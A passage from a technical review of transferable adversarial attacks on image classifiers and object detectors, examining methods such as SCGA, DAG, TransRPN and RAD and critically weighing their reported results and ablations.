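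When given the perturbations without the photographs, the classifiers predicted either the original label or the adversarial one for 73% to 87% of them, compared with 36% to 48% for ordinary Carlini–Wagner perturbations. The perturbations therefore carry content that classifiers recognise, but the percentages combine both labels, so we can't tell how often that content was the original object.

These experiments tested transfer, unlike the dual-perturbation ones. Adding the distance to MI-FGSM raised the fooling rate on unseen classifiers by 10% to 30% on average. With random resizing as well, the attack fooled one victim model on up to 92% of images.

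It isn't clear that the better transfer came from preserving the object for a viewer. The distance is measured with a VGG, so the attack uses two networks, while plain MI-FGSM uses only the surrogate. VGG networks were also among the victims. The printed formula for the MI-FGSM version also adds the gradient of the distance to the gradient of the classification loss. MI-FGSM changes the image to increase its objective, so a positive λ would push the image's VGG features away from those of the original. The distance term would then attack those features instead of limiting how far they change.

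The perturbation budget was also larger than the usual 16 levels. It was 0.4, which is 102 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 23 if it applies to the rescaled values that the classifiers received.

Wang, Wu and colleagues then sent 1,000 images made on classifiers to two object detectors. They counted an attack as successful if the detector found no object or gave it the wrong label. The success rates in per cent were:

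| Surrogate classifier | Carlini–Wagner version, YOLOv3 | Carlini–Wagner version, Faster R-CNN | MI-FGSM version, YOLOv3 | MI-FGSM version, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.0 | 47.8 | 89.8 | 82.7 |
| VGG-19 | 78.8 | 78.2 | 89.5 | 82.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 89.1 | 82.4 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 89.1 | 82.6 |

The rates near 90% on a different task can't be compared with a baseline, because the table has no row for plain MI-FGSM with the same budget, for random noise, or for clean images, on which a detector also makes mistakes. The MI-FGSM version scores almost the same whichever classifier supplied the gradients, which suggests that the amount of distortion mattered more than its exact pattern. Sharing a backbone didn't help either. The Carlini–Wagner version did worst against Faster R-CNN, which used a ResNet-50, when the surrogate was also a ResNet-50.

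The Lagrangian perceptual attack, from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), uses the same kind of distance as a limit. It maximises the classification loss minus a penalty, λ max(0, *D* − ε), that applies only when the distance *D* exceeds a bound ε. The changes tend to drift to the background, even though the formula doesn't refer to any region. This may be because the features behind *D* respond mostly to the object, so changes elsewhere increase *D* less. The drift doesn't suggest that background changes transfer, because the attack was meant for training and testing robust classifiers with full access to them and is therefore evidence only about visibility and white-box strength.

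*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) uses "semantic" to refer to the classifier's features. Its attack moves the features of the altered image away from those of the original and towards those of another image. It also penalises changes to coarse shapes and confines the perturbation to fine detail, so a viewer should still recognise the content even though the classifier no longer does. The paper reports transfer across architectures and datasets. This is more likely due to the feature loss than to the restriction to fine detail, which is meant to preserve the image for the viewer.

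### A generator that keeps its early features steady

The main evidence about generators comes from *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (2026), in which Jeong, Yang and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea developed the semantically consistent generative attack (SCGA). Its generator shrinks the image, passes it through six residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input, and enlarges the result. Most of the perturbation forms in these blocks. The feature maps of the first two blocks still show the object's contours, while the last two blocks mainly add fine, noise-like patterns.

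Jeong and colleagues argue that a generator that loses the outline scatters its perturbation over regions that matter less to unseen models. SCGA is meant to prevent this by training two copies of the generator, a student and a teacher. The student learns by gradient descent. The teacher's weights θ′ are a running average of the student's weights θ:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\eta\,\theta'+(1-\eta)\,\theta$$

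With η = 0.999, a teacher weight of 0.5 moves only to 0.5001 in one step when the student's weight is 0.6. If the student's weight stayed at 0.6, the teacher's would take about 700 steps to get halfway there. The average smooths out short-lived changes in the student, so it should make the teacher's features steadier.

A consistency loss then keeps the student's features close to the teacher's in the first two blocks:

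$$L_{\text{cons}}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{2}w_\ell\,\max\big(0,\ \tau-\cos(g^\ell_s,g^\ell_t)\big)$$

Here *g*<sub>s</sub> and *g*<sub>t</sub> are the student's and teacher's features, cos is their cosine similarity, and the learned weights *w* sum to 1. A block adds nothing to the loss once its similarity reaches the threshold τ, which was 0.6. If the similarities are 0.4 in block 1 and 0.8 in block 2, and both weights are 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0 = 0.1.

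The full objective adds this to the loss of whichever generator attack SCGA builds on. For an attack called BIA, it is

$$L=\cos\big(F(x),F(x')\big)+\lambda L_{\text{cons}}$$

where *F* is an intermediate feature map of the surrogate. Minimising the first term makes the surrogate's features of the altered image unlike those of the original. With λ = 0.7, a surrogate similarity of 0.3 and the consistency loss of 0.1 give a total of 0.37.

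After training, the attacker discards the student and uses the teacher to perturb images. SCGA therefore takes no longer than the original attack to perturb an image, but it lengthened training from 5 hours to 5 hours 40 minutes on one GPU.

### How much SCGA adds

Jeong and colleagues added SCGA to six generator attacks, using a VGG-16 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10/255. CDA trains its generator on the surrogate's class scores, while LTP and BIA train theirs on intermediate features. FACL also manipulates the features' frequencies, and GAMA and PDCL use CLIP to guide training.

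The victims were 21 unseen ImageNet classifiers, 11 of them convolutional networks and the other 10 mostly transformers. ASR here counts only images that the victim classified correctly before the attack. The middle columns of the table are averages of the individual victims' scores.

| Original attack | ASR gain, all victims | ASR gain, convolutional | ASR gain, other types | Further fall in mIoU | Further fall in mAP50 |
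|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 8.55 | 16.64 | −0.34 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| LTP | 8.47 | 10.44 | 6.31 | 0.86 | 1.39 |
| BIA | 1.47 | 1.94 | 0.96 | 1.35 | 0.20 |
| GAMA | 1.44 | 2.45 | 0.33 | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| FACL | 1.35 | 2.54 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| PDCL | 0.09 | 0.31 | −0.15 | 1.04 | 0.73 |

SCGA helps two of the attacks a lot, three a little and one hardly at all. All of CDA's gain comes from convolutional victim models, including 42 points on a single network. If SCGA worked by directing the perturbation at an outline that all models rely on, the transformers should also have become easier to fool. Jeong and colleagues attribute the pattern to CDA's loss, which depends on the class scores of a convolutional surrogate.

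SCGA's gains on detectors and segmentation models are small. Averaged over Faster R-CNN and DETR, mAP50 (mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5) was 61.69 on clean images and between 24.36 and 29.54 under the original attacks. SCGA lowered it by at most another 1.39 points. For segmentation, mIoU was 74.05 on clean images and between 22.90 and 25.34 under the original attacks.

SCGA's gains were larger when the victim models were trained on different datasets from the attacker's. On classifiers of bird species, car models and aircraft types, adding SCGA lowered accuracy by a further 15.12 points with CDA, 9.15 with LTP, 3.96 with BIA and 0.85 with PDCL. In targeted attacks, adding SCGA to CGNC, a CLIP-guided generator, raised the average rate of reaching the target label from 4.84% to 18.18% over seven victim models. Both versions of CGNC were trained for only one pass through the data, so part of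 the gain may come from faster learning.

Steadier features in the generator made little difference to what a viewer would see. PSNR, which measures how close two images are pixel by pixel, improved by 0.02 to 0.68 decibels. A perceptual distance of the kind Demiguise uses stayed the same or got slightly worse.

### Defended models

Against defences, Jeong and colleagues report a higher average ASR when SCGA is added to BIA, but the average hides a clear split:

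| Defence | BIA | BIA with SCGA |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 14.95 | 15.75 |
| Adversarially trained ViT | 11.72 | 11.95 |
| Adversarially trained ConvNeXt | 10.26 | 10.65 |
| JPEG compression | 20.24 | 23.74 |
| Fewer bits per colour value | 40.76 | 45.37 |
| Random resizing and padding | 44.59 | 51.63 |
| Average | 23.75 | 26.52 |

SCGA's gain is 3.5 to 7 points when the defence only processes the image, and less than one point when the victim model was trained on adversarial examples. Simple processing removes fine detail more easily than coarse patterns, so the larger gain may mean that SCGA makes the perturbation coarser. SCGA gave no consistent advantage against the diffusion-based defence DiffPure. In a preliminary test on 1,000 images, adding it to the six attacks sometimes lowered the victim's accuracy and sometimes raised it.

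### When an attack corrects a mistake

An attack can also turn a wrong answer into the right one. Jeong and colleagues introduce the accidental correction rate (ACR) to measure this:

$$\text{ACR}=\frac{\text{images wrong before the attack and right after it}}{\text{images wrong before the attack}}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 750 of 1,000 images right, and an attack makes it misclassify 300 of those, for an ASR of 40%. Of the 250 images it originally got wrong, it now gets 20 right and gives 50 a different wrong label. The ACR is 20/250, or 8%. Accuracy after the attack is 47%, and the fooling rate, which counts every change of label, is 37%. The ASR doesn't count the 20 corrected images.

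SCGA lowered the ACR slightly. Averaged over the unseen classifiers, it fell by 1.57 points for CDA, 0.70 for LTP, 0.21 for BIA and 0.03 for PDCL. On the defended models, it fell from 9.51% to 9.01%. With BIA and SCGA, the ACR averaged 8.32% on undefended classifiers, or about 2% of all images, since these classifiers misclassified roughly a quarter of the clean images.

ACR is the share of initially misclassified images that the perturbation corrects, and ASR is the share of initially correct images that it causes to be misclassified, so subtracting one rate from the other is misleading. With a budget of 4/255, the ACR on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers was 14.4% and the ASR only 7.9%. Accuracy still fell from 90.9% to 85.0%, because far more images were initially right than wrong. ACR peaked at that budget and dropped to 5.6% at 16/255. A faint perturbation sometimes moves a borderline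 image back across the decision boundary, but a stronger one usually moves it further away. Random noise would also correct some errors, so a low ACR is more informative when compared with a noise baseline.

### Does a steadier outline explain the gains?

SCGA's loss has no mask, label or other reference to an object. It trains the student only to match its own running average, so any preservation of the outline would be a by-product. The explanation therefore depends on measurements of the features.

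Jeong and colleagues grouped the cells of each block's feature map into a foreground and a background cluster, then computed the IoU between the foreground cluster and the object's true outline. They measured stability as the standard deviation of this IoU across the blocks. For BIA, the IoU fell from 36.17% in the early blocks to 33.79% in the middle and 30.20% in the late ones, with a standard deviation of 2.82.

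The spread measures how steady the overlap is across blocks, not how much of the object's outline the features keep. A generator whose overlap was 10% in every block would have a spread of zero, the best possible score, even though it had lost the object from the start. For the generators trained with SCGA, the paper reports the spread but not the overlap. In example feature maps, BIA's early blocks showed the object's edges more vividly than SCGA's did.

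Comparing the six original attacks does support the explanation. PDCL and FACL had the steadiest overlap and also transferred best to the bird, car and aircraft classifiers, and the six attacks rank in almost the same order on both measures. But the attacks use different losses, and a better loss might improve transfer and steadiness independently.

A stricter test is whether the attacks that SCGA steadied most also gained most:

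| Original attack | Spread before | Spread with SCGA | Change | ASR gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDCL | 2.08 | 0.71 | −66% | 0.09 |
| FACL | 2.19 | 1.17 | −47% | 1.35 |
| CDA | 2.77 | 1.51 | −45% | 8.55 |
| GAMA | 2.46 | 1.41 | −43% | 1.44 |
| BIA | 2.82 | 2.06 | −27% | 1.47 |
| LTP | 2.59 | 2.98 | +15% | 8.47 |

LTP became less steady and still gained 8.47 points, almost as much as CDA. PDCL became steadier than any other attack and gained almost nothing. Six attacks are too few to establish a reliable correlation between steadiness and gain, but if there is one, it appears to be negative.

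Jeong and colleagues offer two reasons for PDCL's small gain. One is that its CLIP-based loss may override or dilute the structure that SCGA enforces. But the measured spread fell by two thirds, so the consistency loss clearly did affect PDCL's features. The other is saturation, meaning that PDCL already changes the image's overall meaning so strongly that little remains to be gained. That is possible, but FACL was about as strong as PDCL to begin with and still gained 1.35 points. GAMA also uses CLIP and gained as much as BIA, which doesn't.

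A second measurement is the frequency content of the features. Low frequencies carry coarse shapes, and high frequencies carry fine texture. SCGA raised the share of low-frequency energy in CDA's late blocks from 0.77 to 0.96, which Jeong and colleagues count as better preservation of structure. It lowered the share in LTP's late blocks from 0.95 to 0.75, which they describe as restoring detail that LTP lacked. If a shift in either direction counts as an improvement, the measurement is a weak test of the explanation.

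### What the ablations add

Jeong and colleagues also removed or moved parts of SCGA, always with BIA as the original attack. BIA's average ASR on the unseen classifiers was 42.55% alone and 44.02% with the full method, which matches the early blocks. Matching the middle blocks, the late blocks or all six instead gave between 41.67% and 41.87%. These results favour matching the early blocks, as the explanation predicts.

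The order was different for segmentation, where matching the late blocks lowered mIoU to 22.82 and matching the early blocks lowered it to 23.40. By the paper's reasoning, matching the late blocks should have helped less because they have already lost most of the outline. The difference may be due to chance, since three training runs of the full method gave mIoU between 23.02 and 24.33. The choice of block hardly mattered for detection, where mAP50 stayed between 24.52 and 24.69.

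The two early blocks also don't seem to help separately. Matching only block 1 left the unseen classifiers at 47.62% accuracy, and matching only block 2 left them at 48.82%. Both are worse for the attacker than BIA alone (45.17%), although matching both blocks is better (44.13%). If each block helped by preserving the outline, matching either one alone should have given part of the benefit.

Without the consistency loss, the student trains exactly as in BIA, and the attack differs only in using the teacher, whose weights are an average of the student's. Averaging alone lowered the ASR on unseen ImageNet classifiers to 33.37%, nine points below BIA, but raised it from 44.96% to 47.60% on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers. The consistency loss may therefore help partly by keeping the student close to its average, so that averaging does less damage. This would improve the attack whether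 or not the features contained an outline.

Results with a U-Net generator also suggest that early blocks aren't essential. A U-Net, which passes detail directly from its first layers to its last, has only one block at its narrowest point, so there is no early block to single out. SCGA still lowered mIoU by 3.36 points and mAP50 by 1.83, more than it did with the usual generator. The averaged teacher alone accounted for 1.62 points of the 1.83-point drop in mAP50.

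The published version of the paper adds a control in which the teacher is a copy of the student. If the copy is up to date, both produce the same features, so the cosine similarity is 1 and the consistency loss is always zero. Training with or without that loss should then be the same as BIA's. The two runs had ASRs of 42.80% and 41.02%. If they were repeats of BIA, chance alone produced a gap of 1.78 points, which is larger than the 1.47 points that SCGA added.

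Across three training runs with different random seeds, the full method also showed little gain over BIA. The average ASR was 42.75%, 0.2 points above BIA, and the average accuracy was 46.08%, slightly worse for the attacker than BIA's 45.17%. Jeong and colleagues also chose η and λ by comparing results on these test settings, which tends to inflate the chosen version's results. The gain for BIA on unseen ImageNet classifiers may therefore be close to zero. The gains for CDA and LTP are several times larger than any of these differences, so seed variation and tuning don't fully account for them.

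### An experiment that would isolate the cause

Restricting the consistency loss to part of the feature map could test whether the object's outline causes the gain. One generator would match the teacher only in cells on the object, another only in background cells, and a third only in a solid, randomly placed patch. Each would use the same number of cells. If the outline is the cause, the object cells should produce most of the gain. If all three generators gain equally, the cause is more likely to be smoother training.

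Each version would need several training runs, with CDA and LTP as the original attacks because their gains are large enough to break down into parts. The experimenter should test both the student and the teacher to separate the effect of the loss from that of averaging the weights. The experimenter should also report the overlap with the object and how much that overlap varies.

It would also help to know which part of the finished perturbation fools other models. Jeong and colleagues say SCGA concentrates the perturbation on the object, but they also observe that it spreads towards the background in later blocks, and they attribute better transfer to this spread. Their evidence for where the perturbation falls is feature maps and example images. A hard mask could settle this without new training. The experimenter would take finished perturbations from generators with and without SCGA, erase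 them either on the object or on an equally large part of the background, and measure how much transfer each loses. If SCGA works by aiming at the object, erasing the perturbation there should remove most of SCGA's advantage.

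## Attacking object detectors through the object's own region

A detector makes many overlapping predictions for a photograph of a dog, so an attack on the dog's region can target different parts of the detector's computation. The attacker can lower the scores of the candidate boxes that cover the dog, distort the activations in the feature-map cells over the dog, or compute a saliency map for the detection and try to erase that map.

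In most of these attacks, the object's region appears only in the loss, and the perturbation can still change background pixels. The experiments therefore test which predictions or features to disturb rather than which pixels to change.

### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treat detection as many small classification tasks. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), takes every candidate box *t*<sub>n</sub> that covers an object as a target. Each target has a true label *l*<sub>n</sub> and a wrong label *l′*<sub>n</sub>, which the attacker draws at random for each class in the image. DAG then minimises the gap between the two scores, summed over all targets:

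$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f_{l_n}(x',t_n)-f_{l'_n}(x',t_n)\big]$$

Suppose a box over the dog scores 7 for "dog" and 2 for its wrong label, "train". The box adds the difference, 5, to DAG's sum. Once the perturbation has moved the scores to 3 and 4, the detector no longer labels the box "dog", and DAG drops it from the sum so that only boxes still labeled correctly count. At each step, DAG adds up the gradients for those boxes, scales the total so that the largest change to a pixel value is 0.5 levels out of 255, and adds it to the image. It stops when no correct box is left or after 150 steps.

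The choice of boxes to attack matters because a two-stage detector proposes new boxes for the altered image and may classify those correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore kept more overlapping proposals by raising the IoU threshold for removal from 0.70 to 0.90. This increased the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image and made the attack stronger. They targeted proposals whose IoU with an object and confidence score for that object's class were both above 0.1, so a target box could consist mostly of background.

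The table shows mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. The perturbations come from Faster R-CNN detectors with two backbones, ZFNet (an early convolutional network) and VGG-16. R-FCN is another two-stage detector, here with a ResNet-101 backbone.

| Perturbation made on | ZFNet, 2007 data | ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 data | VGG-16, 2007 data | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 78.06 |
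| ZFNet, 2007 data | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 75.87 |
| VGG-16, 2007 data | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 74.79 |
| Both, added together | 3.98 | 21.63 | 7.00 | 71.56 |
| Both, rows and columns shuffled | 58.30 | 61.08 | 68.63 | 77.71 |

DAG's perturbations transferred well to a detector with the same architecture and more training data, but hardly at all to one with a different backbone. They transferred even between two ZFNet detectors with no training images in common, cutting mAP from 56.03 to 25.40.

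Sharing a backbone mattered more for transfer than sharing a task. A perturbation computed on a segmentation model with a VGG-16 backbone lowered the VGG-16 detector's mAP from 68.88 to 56.33 on a set of 687 images. A perturbation computed on the ZFNet detector, which shares the task but not the backbone, lowered it only to 66.63. The segmentation model has no candidate boxes, so the perturbation must transfer through features that the two VGG-16 models share.

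Shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbation removed nearly all of its effect, so its size alone can't explain the results. But shuffling both moves the changes and destroys their pattern, so it is a poor test of whether location matters.

DAG transfers weakly between backbones partly because its perturbations are faint. Their root-mean-square size was only about 0.4 to 0.7 levels out of 255 on the detectors. In a later comparison, described below, a version with larger steps transferred much better.

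### TransRPN

Two-stage detectors find candidate boxes with a region proposal network (RPN), which scores positions in a feature map for how likely they are to hold any object. *TransRPN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021) uses the RPN as the surrogate because it also predicts boxes in a single pass, much like a one-stage detector, so an attack on it should work on both kinds of detector.

They had previously attacked the RPN's outputs, with one loss that lowers the confidence of proposals overlapping an object by more than 0.5 IoU and another that pushes those boxes out of place. TransRPN instead makes the feature maps of the altered image unlike those of the original:

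$$\min_{x'}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(F_i(x),F_i(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le 15$$

The sum runs over three intermediate layers. The loss uses no spatial mask or boxes, so a change in the features over the grass counts just as a change over the dog does. The attack takes up to 20 MI-FGSM steps.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. These are mAP50 scores out of 100 for perturbations generated using an RPN with a VGG-16 backbone. SSD is a one-stage detector, and YOLOv3 here has a MobileNet backbone.

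| Loss | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, VGG-16 | SSD, ResNet-50 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47 | 58 | 41 | 42 | 40 |
| Random noise | 45 | 55 | 39 | 41 | 38 |
| Confidence of object boxes | 2 | 36 | 34 | 39 | 34 |
| Position and size of object boxes | 2 | 22 | 29 | 36 | 27 |
| Features and confidence | 0 | 8 | 14 | 27 | 15 |
| Features alone | 0 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

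Every loss defeats the detector that shares the surrogate's backbone, but only the feature loss transfers well to one-stage detectors. Adding the confidence loss to it makes transfer worse. Li and colleagues explain that losses on the final outputs overfit to the region proposal network (RPN) and divert part of the gradient.

This is evidence against aiming at the object's boxes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the region, because the feature loss covers the whole image and also attacks a different layer than the confidence loss. The ablation doesn't include a feature loss restricted to cells over the object, which would separate the two effects.

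The results also depend heavily on the surrogate. With a ResNet-50 RPN, the feature loss lowered YOLOv3 only to 17 and the ResNet-50 version of SSD only to 31. Both surrogates use the same proposal mechanism, so it can't explain why the VGG-16 version transferred so well. The attack targets layers in the backbone, so the transfer more likely comes from features that many backbones share than from a weakness common to all proposal networks.

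Results for an earlier attack, UEA, support the same conclusion. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) trains UEA's perturbation generator with both a class loss and a feature loss. In a comparison by Li and colleagues on VOC images, SSD scored 68 without an attack, 64 under DAG, 26 under TransRPN and 20 under UEA. All the models in the comparison used VGG-16, which probably makes TransRPN and UEA, the two attacks on features, look more transferable than they are.

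TransRPN also worked against instance segmentation models, which outline each object separately. It cut Mask R-CNN's mAP50 from 54 to 2 and that of YOLACT, which has no RPN, from 49 to 7.

### Relevance Attack on Detectors

A feature loss can transfer well without targeting the object, but one that targets the object's salient parts might transfer better. *Relevance Attack on Detectors* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea from Attack on Attention, which scatters a classifier's heat map. Its attack, RAD, suppresses a relevance map of the surrogate detector.

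Existing versions of relevance propagation explain a single class output, but a detector has a class output for every box. RAD therefore picks a set *T* of *m* outputs, here the 20 with the highest confidence, and starts from all of them together. If *y*<sub>n</sub> is the probability at output *n*, its starting relevance is

$$R_n=\begin{cases}y_n(1-y_n)&\text{if } n\in T\\[4pt]-\dfrac{1}{m}\,y_n\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_{t_i}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

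Suppose *T* holds two outputs, a dog with probability 0.9 and a skateboard with probability 0.6. Their starting values are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An output outside *T*, such as "cat" with probability 0.1, starts with −½ × 0.1 × 1.5 = −0.075. The negative values reduce the relevance of pixels that support outputs outside *T*. Propagating all the values back gives one map *h*(*x*, *T*) for all the chosen detections.

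RAD then changes the image to suppress this map:

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_k-\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_1/N}\Big),\qquad g=\frac{\partial h(x_k,T)}{\partial x_k}$$

*N* is the number of colour values, so the attack divides the gradient by its average size instead of taking its sign. With α = 2, a value with three times the average gradient moves by 6 levels in one step, while a value with a tenth of the average moves by 0.2. This lets the perturbation concentrate on some parts of the image, which a sign attack can't do. In the published example, RAD's perturbation follows distinct structures.

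The paper defines the loss as the relevance map and doesn't state how to reduce the map to the single number that a gradient requires. If the attack sums the map's values, the result depends almost entirely on the output scores, because relevance propagation roughly preserves the total. RAD would then be closer to an ordinary attack on scores than its name suggests.

The choice of outputs to attack made a large difference. Without further refinements, attacking the class outputs of YOLOv3 cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN victim from 40.7 to 20.5, while attacking the box-size outputs cut it only to 32.5. Choosing 10, 20 or 30 boxes gave almost the same results.

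### Results on eight unseen detectors

Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on YOLOv3 for all 5,000 COCO validation images, with a budget of 16 levels and ten steps. The full attack also averages the gradient over four copies of the image whose pixel values are divided by different powers of two (scale averaging). The table gives the mAP of the eight victim models, with averages calculated from the individual scores. "Noise" means resizing the image and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 9 levels. "Generator" is an attack that trains a perturbation generator on paintings, with an Inception-v3 classifier as its surrogate.

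| Victim | No attack | Noise | DAG | Generator | RAD without scale averaging | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 16.4 | 18.1 | 14.6 |
| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 21.3 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 26.8 | 26.6 | 24.3 | 20.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.5 | 34.3 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 22.6 | 19.1 |
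| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 45.7 | 37.5 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 22.3 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 39.9 | 35.0 |
| Average | 42.4 | 35.2 | 27.5 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 21.1 |

By the paper's own numbers, RAD more than halved the mAP of six of the eight detectors, although the paper claims it did so for all eight. Hybrid Task Cascade lost just under half its mAP, and EfficientDet, the most accurate detector, lost about a third. These drops should be compared with the noise control, in which resizing and noise alone lowered mAP by 7.2 points on average.

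How much the relevance map adds depends on which version of RAD is compared with DAG. Chen and colleagues replaced DAG's very small steps with RAD's update rule, but it is unclear whether they also gave DAG scale averaging. If they did, RAD's 6.4-point lead is a fair comparison. If not, DAG should be compared with RAD without scale averaging, which leads by only 2.5 points. The two attacks also target different numbers of boxes, with this version of DAG attacking 3,000.

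The generator's result is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on the object's region. The generator is trained without a detector or boxes, yet it averages 26.5, slightly better than DAG and 1.5 points worse than the relevance attack without scale averaging. Much of the transfer between detectors apparently doesn't require knowing where the objects are.

RAD damaged Faster R-CNN's detections more than DAG did on three measures. The accuracy of the box labels was 58.0% under RAD and 63.3% under DAG, and the average overlap with the true boxes was 35.6% compared with 41.7%. Average recall, which falls when the detector misses objects, was 29.0% compared with 35.3%.

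### Instance segmentation and the AOCO dataset

Perturbations that RAD computed on detectors also reduced instance segmentation accuracy. Cascade Mask R-CNN had a segmentation mAP of 39.4 on clean images and 31.9 in the noise control. RAD lowered it to 18.6 with YOLOv3 as the surrogate, 11.9 with RetinaNet and 11.1 with Mask R-CNN. The drop of over 70% on unseen models that the paper highlights therefore applies only when the surrogate is Mask R-CNN, which itself performs instance segmentation.

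Chen and colleagues released the altered images as Adversarial Objects in COntext (AOCO). The dataset contains 5,000 images for testing detectors, made by attacking YOLOv3, and 5,000 for testing instance segmentation, made by attacking Mask R-CNN. Both sets use the same COCO photographs, and the attacks changed pixel values by a root-mean-square of about 6.5 levels.

AOCO is a quick test that needs no new attack, but a high score is hard to interpret. EfficientDet keeps an mAP of 35.0 on the detection half, more than any other victim model. It may be more robust, or it may differ more from YOLOv3. Distinguishing these explanations would require an attack computed on EfficientDet itself.

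### Do detectors share relevance maps?

Chen and colleagues attribute RAD's transfer to relevance maps depending on the image and hardly at all on the model, so suppressing the surrogate's map should also suppress the victim's. Their direct evidence is a set of example images, including a stop sign for which three detectors give similar maps. They don't report an overlap score across many images or a test of whether detectors with more similar maps are easier to attack.

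The choice of surrogate made a large difference, whereas it should have made little if the maps were independent of the model. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell to 17.0 with YOLOv3 as the surrogate, but only to 25.7 with RetinaNet and 26.5 with Mask R-CNN. Mask R-CNN was the weakest surrogate even though it has the same type of backbone as this Faster R-CNN.

Those detection results don't fit well with the segmentation results. With Mask R-CNN as the surrogate, Cascade Mask R-CNN's detection mAP fell only to 33.1, while its segmentation mAP fell to 11.1. The model draws its masks inside the boxes it detects, so the two scores normally move together. The choice of surrogate mattered in both tests, but the tests rank the three surrogates in nearly opposite orders. The two tests may have used different settings.

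The victim models' maps also changed during successful attacks but, as with Attack on Attention, the wrong predictions may have caused the change rather than the reverse. ATA, the closest equivalent for classifiers, transferred hardly better than I-FGSM.

The LiDAR experiments and the cross-tests by Jiang and colleagues support a weaker version of the claim. Different models' maps of relevant pixels may well overlap on much of the object without being identical. Relevant pixels can also lie outside an object's box, so even a shared map wouldn't necessarily be limited to the object.

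### Suppressing the object and strengthening its borders

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, make the feature loss depend on the object again. Their attack suppresses the strong backbone features that correspond to objects and amplifies the features around the objects' boundaries. A dog, for example, normally stands out in the feature map because activations are high over it and low next to it. The attack reduces that contrast, which should make it harder for a detector to locate the dog's boundary.

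This attack uses the surroundings as well as the object, unlike one that only weakens the object's features. Ding and colleagues report better transfer than earlier methods on one-stage and two-stage detectors, convolutional and transformer detectors, and detectors with and without predefined anchor boxes. The method also includes purpose-built data augmentation. Changing the input substantially improves attacks on classifiers, so the overall result can't be credited to the object-aware loss alone.

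*MFA* is a physical attack on several feature layers. It uses the detector's predicted locations and classes to score how much each layer contributes, then disrupts the features that matter most for the object. The rationale, as with FIA, is that attacking the final outputs overfits to one model.

### Adding an object that isn't there

The effect of weighting features by region is easier to see in an attack with a different goal. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, make a detector report an object, such as a cat, in a picture that contains none. They take a guide image *x*<sup>g</sup> with a cat in it and move the victim image's features towards the guide's:

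$$\min_{x'}\ \frac{1}{HW}\sum_k\big\|w_k\odot\big(F^k(x')-F^k(x^g)\big)\big\|^2,\qquad w_k=\max(\alpha_k,0)\cdot\max\big(F^k(x^g),0\big)$$

*H* and *W* are the height and width of the feature map. The class attention α<sub>k</sub> is the same average gradient that Grad-CAM uses, and it picks out the channels that raise the score for "cat". The spatial attention is the guide's positive activations, which tend to be higher over objects than over background. Suppose a channel has α = 0.5 and its activation is 4 over the cat and 1 over the wall. The weights are then 2 over the cat and 0.5 over the wall. The loss squares them, so a mismatch over the cat adds 16 times as much to the loss as an equal mismatch over the wall.

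The ablation changes only the weights and keeps the budget, number of steps and guide images fixed. The attack uses the sign of the gradient, so the overall size of the weights has no effect. Success rates are percentages averaged over eight target classes on 1,000 COCO images. The budget was 16 levels for Faster R-CNN and 8 for YOLOv5, which the attack fooled almost every time at 16.

| Weights | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 |
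|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 90.9 |
| Spatial attention | 29.0 | 94.0 |
| Class attention | 32.0 | 94.8 |
| Both | 42.1 | 96.1 |

Without attention weights, the attack uses part of its small perturbation budget to reproduce the background, such as the wall behind a cat. On Faster R-CNN, attention to channels and positions together added 15.8 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. Channel attention alone helped more than position attention alone, so attention to the object is only partly about location here.

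All of these are white-box results. Zhang and colleagues also computed one perturbation for a set of images and applied it to 200 new ones. It succeeded on 42.6% of them against Faster R-CNN and 78.8% against YOLOv5. They call this generalisation, but it doesn't show that the perturbation would fool a detector other than the one it was computed on.

### ColorFD: choosing where to put patches

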